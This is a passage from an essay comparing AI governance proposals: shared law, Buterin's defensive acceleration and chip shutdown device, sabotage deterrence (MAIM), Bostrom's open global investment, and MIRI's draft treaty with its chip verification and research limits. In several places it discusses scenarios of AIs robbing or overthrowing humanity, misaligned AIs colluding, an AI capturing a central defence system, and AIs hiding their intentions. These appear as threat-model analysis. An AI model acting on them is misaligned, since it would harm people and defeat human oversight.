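Many of Hanson's readers asked why powerful robots wouldn't exterminate people. He answered in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because the attack would be hard to organise and partly because blond people might be the next victims. A group with many ties to the rest of society is especially hard to attack, because its members will hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another target. Hanson therefore advised against sending uploads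 (software copies of human minds) to live in space, taxing them heavily or treating them as property.

One reader objected that genocide is not rare. Hanson accepts that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have different cultures, which partly explains why it is not rare. People and AIs could differ more than any two human groups ever have.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, at first thought that law would protect people only while AIs were about as strong as people. She expected a much stronger AI to steal a person's property whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the person could produce with it.

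She later changed her mind somewhat, because this reasoning considers only one AI and one person. In her account, law works because the members of a very large group commit in advance to defend whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, and the recruits have to worry that they will be in the next minority. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both might restrain AIs.

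Grace thought people would be safer with many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all living under the same laws. She considered an obvious line between people and machines dangerous because it could make robbing people worthwhile. Suppose a hundred equally rich AIs could each become 1 per cent richer by robbing humanity. If the robbery created a 5 per cent chance that each AI would later lose everything in the same way, they would do better to leave people alone. But if they all regarded people as a special case, and the chance was only half a per cent, they would gain from the robbery.

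Her second argument for law is that it is easier to check whether someone follows a rule than whether they have good values. If customers pay a company to make cheap red paint, it may pollute a river they also care about. A court can find out whether the company broke a pollution law, but nobody can easily tell whether all its decisions serve the public's values. It would be harder still for people to judge the values of an AI much cleverer than they are.

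These proposals all depend on no AI, or small group of AIs, being stronger than the rest combined. Grace accepted that such an AI could ignore the law, and that if the first AI were tremendously powerful, its values might matter most. Hanson assumed that robots would gain power gradually and peacefully. If they did, and one law bound all of them everywhere, the result might count as a singleton, since a singleton doesn't need a central office. But it would still lack the rulers and officials that Hanson fears in a world government.

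### Defence without a central guard

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make the world harder to attack, an approach he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other because free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. When attack is easier, people may fight until the strongest rules, or submit to a protector who stays in charge permanently.

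Buterin's most detailed example is disease. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together would reduce the spread 18-fold. Someone with measles who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The estimates are rough and assume that most people adopt the measures, but no part of the plan requires a government to watch everyone.

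Buterin is similarly optimistic about computer security. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many weaknesses, but if software developers had one too, they could remove the bugs before releasing their programs. He also wants people to have their own AI, loyal to them, that checks what they read for AI-generated propaganda. It wouldn't need to be quite as capable as the AI trying to persuade them.

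Buterin presents this as an alternative to the universal surveillance that people often think Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis requires. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down the wolves. He adds that a powerful AI could capture a central defence system and use it to attack. A world authority that relied on AI would have this weakness. Thousands of separate defences would be harder for an AI to take over.

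Buterin calls defence unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so d/acc offers little against an AI with that kind of lead. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or a hundredfold gain in computing power. Whoever made the leap could quickly find all the other improvements and take over everything. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough for others to keep up. That makes him wary of American companies that race to beat China, and of blanket opposition to publishing model weights.

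Kokotajlo replied to Vitalik Buterin in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He doubted that politicians would have a trustworthy AI nearly as good as the leading one, because the leading developer's closest rivals would have been just as careless in their hurry to catch up. He also argued that strong computer security would not save a country like France if it left the country facing a robot army built with the combined industry of the United States and China.

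Even several equally capable AIs might not protect people. Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that all of them could be misaligned and might agree to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Tom Davidson replied that one of them might betray the others for a reward, and that people could make more credible promises than the plotting AIs because people have courts and contracts. This is close to Hanson's hope that law will make cooperation worthwhile. Finnveden thought people probably wouldn't offer enough and might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Nobody can test these predictions yet, but they show that d/acc needs more than one leading AI, and that at least one of them has to be on humanity's side.

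Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that building one dominant aligned AI is not the only way forward. He would prefer countries to govern AGI development together, which he thinks could work even if attack is easier than defence.

The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be no time to build all these defences, and governments will also have to slow down dangerous AI. He prefers to do this through liability rules, under which users of AI would pay for the harm they caused, and the companies that develop and supply it might too. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and does catastrophic damage, which would encourage everyone to secure their computers.

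If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not those in ordinary computers, would contain a device that needed new signatures every week from all three of a group of major international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Any one of the bodies could halt most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. Although Buterin's philosophy began with distrust of central control, he would give global institutions this power in an emergency, but no other power over anyone. He considers the arrangement temporary. He expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later.

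### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another by threats. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

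A rival state would have reason to sabotage a superintelligence project whether or not it expected the project to work, because success could give the project's owner a decisive strategic advantage and failure could release an AI that nobody controlled. The rival might begin by secretly corrupting a model, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence alone, and the race would slow down without any authority above the states.

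*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may emerge by default, and gives several precedents. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear research, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software, and the United States used cyberattacks against North Korea's. These efforts did not all succeed, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

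The earlier race game can be used to calculate how reliable sabotage must be to deter racing. In that game, a state could expect a payoff of 68 from racing alone and 50 from mutual caution. Suppose successful sabotage returns both states to caution, but the racer also loses 10 in ruined equipment, leaving it with 40. Racing then stops being worthwhile only if the sabotage succeeds at least 64 per cent of the time. A rival that notices 70 per cent of secret projects and can stop 80 per cent of those it notices will succeed only 56 per cent of the time, which is too low to deter racing. Noticing 90 per cent of projects would raise its success rate to 72 per cent, above the threshold.

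AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states cannot reliably observe the AI progress they would need to deter. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a new training method might exist only in a few researchers' files. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that deterrence requires a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect, and at which stopping a project still prevents it from producing an AI smarter than people. If progress from that stage to superintelligence took only weeks, a rival might learn of the danger too late to stop it.

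Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, and such an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, on uncertain evidence, to prevent something that may never happen. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the race for superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. Accidents could add to the confusion. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a foreign laboratory, its government might easily believe that a rival state had sent them.

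Better security could also make the threats more extreme. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, a rival could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. A state would then have to risk war with a nuclear power over what it believed was happening inside a computer. The forum essay *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* denies that MAIM leads to a stable result at all. It argues that states would never settle into strategies that none of them wanted to change, and that the uncertainty would encourage miscalculation.

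Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower will stand by while a rival turns its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful task is to make those threats predictable. This is a good answer to critics who assume that the alternative is a peaceful race, but it makes MAIM less of an alternative to global institutions than it first appears. For the threats to be predictable, states would have to agree on which projects are intolerable and let others verify that they are not building one, and much of that would belong in a treaty with inspections.

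### Letting the whole world buy shares

Bostrom has considered much stronger forms of global control than most writers on AI, but his most recent proposal is close to the present system. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests leaving AGI to one or more companies, regulated by their home country's government, and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. He intends this for the period before superintelligence and offers it for comparison with other plans, without firmly committing to it.

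In his example, the company is American and publicly traded. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The US government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing an unsafe model, but promises not to nationalise it or tax away its profits. The company places some of its data centres abroad so that Washington cannot easily seize everything. It might even build them to shut down if, for instance, two-thirds of a group of countries withhold a regular coded message.

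The plan relies on property rights because investors and courts already understand them. If powerful people in many countries own part of the company, they have a reason to protect it, and their governments have a little less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom thinks existing companies would also accept the plan more readily than one that put them out of business.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a nationalised American project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If only Americans owned the project, in equal shares, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, giving a coefficient of about 0.96. He puts the figure for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

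The comparison has two weaknesses. It uses share ownership in general, but founders and early investors own much of today's AI companies. It also measures wealth better than control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, they would have 91 per cent of the votes. He offers the numbers only as an illustration and wants both votes and profits distributed widely, but founders might insist on keeping the votes.

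The same formula gives 0 for a project in which everyone in the world has an equal stake, and about 0.91 for one shared equally by the citizens of the eight democracies that Forethought considers likely partners. By Bostrom's measure, his model does better than an American government project but not better than a coalition of governments.

Bostrom accepts that a project run by the United Nations could include more people, but he doubts that anyone will create one. The governments and companies that now hold power would have little reason to agree to it or pay for it. Negotiating a treaty could take a long time, and international organisations are often slow and may be unable to compete with private companies. None of them runs a leading AI project today. Such a project would also have to keep secrets while employing people from nearly 200 countries. A joint project would not by itself end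 the race, because countries could continue their own projects. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by building a rival satellite network.

Bostrom also argues that American law protects foreign shareholders better than it protects foreign governments. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain continued cooperation on atomic energy. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. But property is also vulnerable when states are in conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have reason to fear similar treatment if it relied on shares in an American AGI company.

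Shares may not be enough to stop a race. If each state in the earlier game owned 20 per cent of the other's gains, a lone racer would expect about 58, still more than the 50 from mutual caution. Racing would stop being worthwhile only if each owned about 35 per cent. Bostrom himself says that investment would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

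Readers raised further objections when the paper appeared on LessWrong. Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, complained that the plan would give enormous wealth or influence to founders and investors who had increased the risk of extinction. Bostrom replied that society should hesitate to punish people afterwards for investments that its rules allowed, but that it could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion. When another reader pointed out that China protects investors poorly, Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version of the plan less likely but no less desirable.

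Another reader saw nothing in the plan to stop an AI, or a company using one, from trying to take over the world. Bostrom accepted that it does not particularly deal with an AI that acts on its own, and said that rival plans have the same gap. But he thinks his model offers two chances to prevent a disaster, because both the company and the host government can refuse to go ahead. In a government project, only the government can refuse. The company's power to refuse may be worth little if its investors want a quick return. It is worth even less if there are several companies, because one that refuses may lose its place to another that doesn't.

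### Could any of them stop one reckless developer?

Part of the case for a world authority is the danger from one reckless developer. How well the four proposals deal with that danger depends largely on whether a powerful government protects the developer.

| Proposal | The developer's own government wants to stop it | A major power protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared law | Courts and regulators can act, if they know in time | Other powers would have to enforce the law together |
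| Defensive technology | It may limit the damage but doesn't stop the project | The same, unless the project has left everyone else far behind |
| Threat of sabotage | Foreign sabotage is probably unnecessary | Rivals may stop or delay the project, if they notice it and dare to act |
| Open global investment | The company's board or the government can refuse | Foreign shareholders can object, but the host government decides |

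In the easier case, the government already has the power it needs, and the proposals mostly give it or the developer better reasons to be careful. Lawsuits are useless after extinction, for example, but a commenter on Bostrom's paper recalled Hanson's suggestion that AI companies should be liable for heavy payments after near misses. A company that might owe more than it could afford would have to buy insurance, and the insurer would then have reason to check the company's precautions. This works only if a government imposes the rule and near misses come before a catastrophe.

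When a major power protects the developer, sabotage is the only one of the four main mechanisms that could stop the project without that power's consent. It is also the most likely to start a war, and it works best against a few large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on different measures against terrorists and other rogue groups, mainly denying them dangerous capabilities. If Buterin is right that a laptop will match today's supercomputer in about five years, such groups will eventually have the computing power they need, and no rival state could sabotage every laptop.

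Buterin's chips could stop a protected project without an attack, if the project used them and nobody had found a way to bypass the device. But the countries that design and make advanced chips would first have to agree to install the device and to let international bodies decide whether their own data centres keep running.

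## Would a treaty on superintelligence amount to a world government?

Vitalik Buterin's device for shutting down AI chips would require an international agreement, which some people who reject a world state want governments to start negotiating. The most detailed proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban the development of superintelligence, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection, and let members attack a data centre used to break the rules.

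A treaty on superintelligence would not be a world government in the usual sense, because it would have no army, no power to tax and no authority over anything except AI. But most countries would have little say in its rules and no easy way to leave. If dangerous AI became cheaper to build, enforcing the ban would also mean watching more people every year.

Early proposals for a pause were milder. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which people worried about AI agreed on little except roughly what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models that took more computing power to train than, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4, and would either leave smaller models alone or put them under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. MIRI's limit is less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

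### What MIRI's draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) contains the full draft, which would limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Anyone could use up to 10²² without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an official list. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models but not greatly improve them.

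Calculations are hard to count from outside, so the draft treaty controls the chips that perform them. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored building. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and nobody could sell or move AI chips without approval. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² calculations in about a week, but it would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴.

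Better methods can make a model more capable without extra computing power, so the draft restricts research on more efficient training, training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Each country would have an agency to punish illegal research, while international officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI cites as precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, even when a private citizen works it out.

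A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If any country, including one outside the treaty, tried to develop superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, seize chips or launch cyberattacks. As a last resort, they could bomb the facility. They would have to explain each attack publicly, stop when the danger had passed and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

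### Who would govern whom?

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. They could admit other countries, but until then the other 191 UN members would have no vote. The two could also amend the treaty for everyone, whereas an amendment to an ordinary treaty usually binds only the states that accept it.

To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A country that never joined would face the same threat and could not buy advanced AI chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing state dismantle anything.

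The draft's rules are much weaker for the United States and China. Either could veto a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, and the Council could not find either in breach without that country's consent. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

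The United States and China would each have inspectors at the other's declared sites and would keep using their own satellites and spies. But if the United States found a secret Chinese project, it would have to rely on persuasion, sanctions, withdrawal or the threat of force, much as it would without a treaty.

The draft therefore comes closest to world government for weaker countries. Even for them, its authority would cover only AI, and the Council's members would pay its budget. It would not be a singleton, because it could not overrule the United States or China. But if those two always agreed, they could impose a single AI policy on almost everyone else.

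Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They consider the present course more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely soon, but less so if progress is slow and several companies keep pace with one another.

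MIRI doesn't expect governments to agree to all this at once. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next would come secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, followed by limits that both sides could verify. The incident channel the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, though neither government has accepted a limit on training.

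### A single laboratory, an inspectorate or a shared company

MIRI's draft would stop everyone from building superintelligence. An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would have let a single international laboratory, and no one else, develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban training above a limit everywhere else, and the paper suggested 10²⁴ calculations, the figure MIRI later chose. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs, and export controls would keep AI chips from countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

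MAGIC would be among the most secure places on Earth, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for leaking secrets. The laboratory would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and expand them only after proving them safe. It would share the benefits, such as new medicines, with every member.

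The MAGIC plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946. Both would give the dangerous work to the same people who policed everyone else. If MAGIC succeeded, its governing board could acquire the power that Forethought fears the first AGI project would gain. Hausenloy and colleagues left aside whether governments would accept the ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a similar moratorium as a draft treaty, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

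An agency with only the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be far weaker than a world government. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but it depends on states for much of its intelligence and for any use of force. In 1993, after members supplied evidence of undeclared plutonium in North Korea, the agency demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not make it disarm.

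Forethought has suggested the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for building AGI jointly. Intelsat's members invested in a shared satellite network and received votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. The American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent, so the United States could lead without owning everything. Comsat's share fell as other countries invested more, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent.

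Members who wanted to use a rival satellite network had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations. A project with no more power than that could not stop a member from building its own AGI. It would need a treaty like MIRI's to prevent this, unless it built superintelligence first and could force members to comply in some other way.

| Power | MIRI's draft | MAGIC | Agency with the IAEA's powers | Project with Intelsat's rules |
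|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Yes, though the US and China can each veto short-notice visits | Members check one another | Yes, under an agreement with each state | None |
| Licensing | Approves medium-sized training runs and bans larger ones | Bans large runs outside its own laboratory | None | Members consult before joining a rival project, then decide for themselves |
| Sanctions | The Council can call for them | Export controls | Other states decide | Expulsion |
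| Use of force | By members, as a last resort | None specified | None | None |
| Taxation | None; Council members pay | None specified | None; members pay dues | None; members invest |
| Binding courts | None; the Council settles disputes | None specified | The International Court of Justice, for disputes about the agency's statute | Binding arbitration |
| Right of exit | Yes, after surrendering large AI clusters | None specified | Yes | Yes |

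None of the four can tax, and only MIRI's draft provides for the use of force. A world state would have every power in the table except perhaps the last, because it might not allow withdrawal.

### What would a world court add?

MIRI's draft treaty does not provide for a court. The Executive Council would settle disputes, so the two countries most able to build superintelligence would judge complaints against themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, encourages members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice.

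States can give the International Court the consent it needs by submitting a particular dispute, joining a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or making a general declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. More than 70 countries have made such a declaration, including only one permanent member of the Security Council, Britain. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States, which rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

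A treaty could give the court compulsory jurisdiction over AI disputes, meaning that every member would have to accept its authority, with no exceptions. The Netherlands could then sue the United States for allowing an illegal training run, and the United States could not block the case by withholding its consent. A judgment from independent judges would also give other countries a stronger reason to impose sanctions than an accusation from a rival would.

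The court would still depend on inspectors for evidence and on states to carry out its rulings. It might also be too slow. Full cases at the International Court of Justice often take years, though it can issue emergency orders much sooner. Ukraine requested an emergency order two days after Russia invaded in February 2022. Less than three weeks later, the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia ignored the order.

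Trade law shows that compulsory jurisdiction can work without a world police force. From 1995, a country that lost a case at the World Trade Organization could no longer block the ruling, and if it refused to comply, the winner could impose tariffs on its goods. The system handled hundreds of disputes, but it depended on the support of powerful members. After the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, the appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019. Tariffs would also do little to remedy a violation if the losing country had already built a superintelligence.

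The best-known plan for a court with such powers is *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), in which the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed giving the International Court compulsory jurisdiction over disputes that threatened peace. They did not think the court could work alone, so they also wanted to create a world police force and disarm every state.

MIRI's draft mentions courts mainly in a footnote, where MIRI suggests treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court could then try researchers, but it has no power over states, and neither the United States nor China belongs to it.

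### Why Barnett thinks a lasting ban leads to a world state

How strong MIRI's proposed authority would need to be depends partly on how long it has to last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that keeping a ban in force for more than a few decades would probably require a world government, and perhaps a police state.

Barnett first argues that if one country cheated and developed advanced AI while everyone else held back, it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have tried for years to eliminate tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward, and have failed because each haven profits from undercutting the others. If some countries refused to join a ban, the members might have to go to war to bring them in.

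Cheating would also become easier. Using an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett suggests that developers may eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than that without producing AGI, so the estimate refers to what better methods might achieve.

The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, the same rate of progress would bring the price back down in seven to ten years. Better methods would further reduce the cost of training dangerous AI. These can come from small experiments or papers posted online, so stopping them might mean policing what scientists say to one another. Once ordinary computers could train dangerous AI, the authority would need to monitor the general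 public.

Barnett admits that his conclusion is uncertain, and he would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that.

Some of his own examples suggest that long bans do not always need a world government. The three countries that agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground never resumed, and many countries' bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. But powerful AI would be much harder to give up, since cloning a person would not make a country rich and the test ban still allowed underground tests.

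Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, because nuclear weapons can make a weak country much more secure. Only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive even one misaligned superintelligence. Their treaty therefore has to do better than the treaties they cite as precedents.

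States have also used force to support arms control. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi weapons sites in 1998 after Iraq obstructed inspectors. Arms control has therefore worked without a world state, but powerful countries have sometimes policed it, a role MIRI would write into the treaty.

### What inspectors could check today

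Inspectors would have an advantage at first, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. Governments that watched these companies could follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

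In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and ask when each kind of check would stop working. They think inspectors could keep control of new chips and prevent misuse of chips in monitored buildings. As a last resort, officials could halt the chip factories or cut the power to a building. A factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build secretly, at least for the next few years.

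Finding chips that people already own is much harder. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's limit is 16 H100s, so below 10,000 chips, inspectors would rely increasingly on sales records, power use, informants and local police.

The research organisation Epoch AI searched public information for large data centres and located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could name the owners of 15.7 million. Governments would find many more because they could search tax records and question suppliers. But if they found 99 per cent, about 200,000 chips would still be missing, enough to fill 20 data centres with 10,000 chips each or more than 12,000 clusters of 16.

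Those missing chips would matter less over time if their owners could not replace them when they broke. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when a country joins. This is a good reason to start early, before companies make millions more chips. But the analysis covers specialised AI chips and leaves out ordinary computers, which are central to Barnett's argument.

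Export controls could provide some practice in verifying a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The check could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip from Texas to Asia, but a government would still have to act on that finding.

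It is also difficult to find out what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The record is only raw evidence of how someone used the chips, and inspectors would need other methods to show that the use was legal. Scher and colleagues expected the most secure controls inside chips to take two to five years to develop, and would rely on people at the site until then.

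Research is the hardest thing to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and others may prove undesirable. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Intelligence agencies might be able to track that many people, but tens of thousands attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The more of them who could make a dangerous discovery, the closer enforcement would come to the policing of speech that worries Barnett.

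National governments would do most of this policing, so the treaty could encourage police states without creating a world state, particularly in countries whose courts cannot restrain the police. Inspectors from rival countries would look for violations of the AI rules, but their job would not include protecting citizens from abuse by their own government.

### How quickly could small clusters become dangerous?

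Scher and colleagues cite Ho and others (2024), who found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. If this continued, the number of chips needed after *t* years would be the original number divided by 3ᵗ. The table starts with a system that takes 10,000 H100s to train. Its other two columns show what might happen if a research ban slowed progress but did not stop it.

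| Years after the ban | Chips needed if methods improve 3-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 1.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 4,444 | 8,264 |
| 4 | 123 | 1,975 | 6,830 |
| 6 | 14 | 878 | 5,645 |
| 10 | Less than 1 | 173 | 3,855 |

At the historical rate, a system that needed a large data centre would need fewer than MIRI's 16 chips within six years. If the number of chips needed fell 1.5-fold a year, this would take 16 years, and at 1.1-fold about 68. The table assumes that chips do not improve and that each training run takes equally long. A cheat who trained for longer could use fewer chips.

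MIRI and Barnett largely agree about this danger. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They do not know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try. They want to restrict research so that governments never have to decide whether to do so. Barnett doubts that anyone could restrict research without a global police force.

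Methods may improve more slowly under a ban than they have in the past. The historical rate comes from a period when companies spent heavily on research and published much of it, and the treaty would take away their money, their largest computers and their freedom to publish. Hardware prices may also fall more slowly than in Barnett's figures, because the draft would restrict the design of better chips. But progress is uneven, and one discovery like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could undo years of enforcement. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.

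AI could also do the research itself. Scher and colleagues wanted a treaty before anyone trained a system that could automate much of AI development. Once such a system existed, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would be more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a treaty may already need stronger powers than those in the 2025 draft.

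### Would a shorter pause avoid the problem?

A short ban would need much less enforcement. At the historical rate of improvement, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train would still take about 11,000 after two years, enough for satellites to find the data centre. After ten years it would take two chips. A ban that allowed the one or two extra years of alignment research Amodei wants would therefore not require governments to search people's homes, but one lasting several decades might.

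Barnett doubts that a pause would stay short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. People might also demand proof that advanced AI was safe before they lifted a ban, and nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. A long pause could also be more dangerous to end, because developers with years of unused computing power might suddenly build much more capable systems. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

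MIRI's draft has no end date, and its restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them when alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that the methods work, and there is a cautious AI project under global supervision. Governments would then have to decide who controls that project, so even a successful ban might only postpone the argument over a world authority.

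The treaty could instead expire after two years unless both the American and Chinese governments renewed it. Either government could then end the ban by doing nothing, so the ban would be much less likely to become permanent by accident. But MIRI thinks even five years might be too short to solve alignment, and a government that wanted to race could spend the two years preparing for the treaty to expire.

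## How much do politics, profession and self-interest explain the reluctance?

Technologists may be reluctant to support world government for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. Many early writers on superintelligence were libertarians, and most people in the field trained in technical subjects. The phrase "world government" also reminds many listeners of conspiracy theories, and AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. Each explanation predicts who should be reluctant and who shouldn't, so we can compare it with the record. Much of that record is anecdotal, since it shows what particular people wrote or did but not why.

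### Libertarian beginnings

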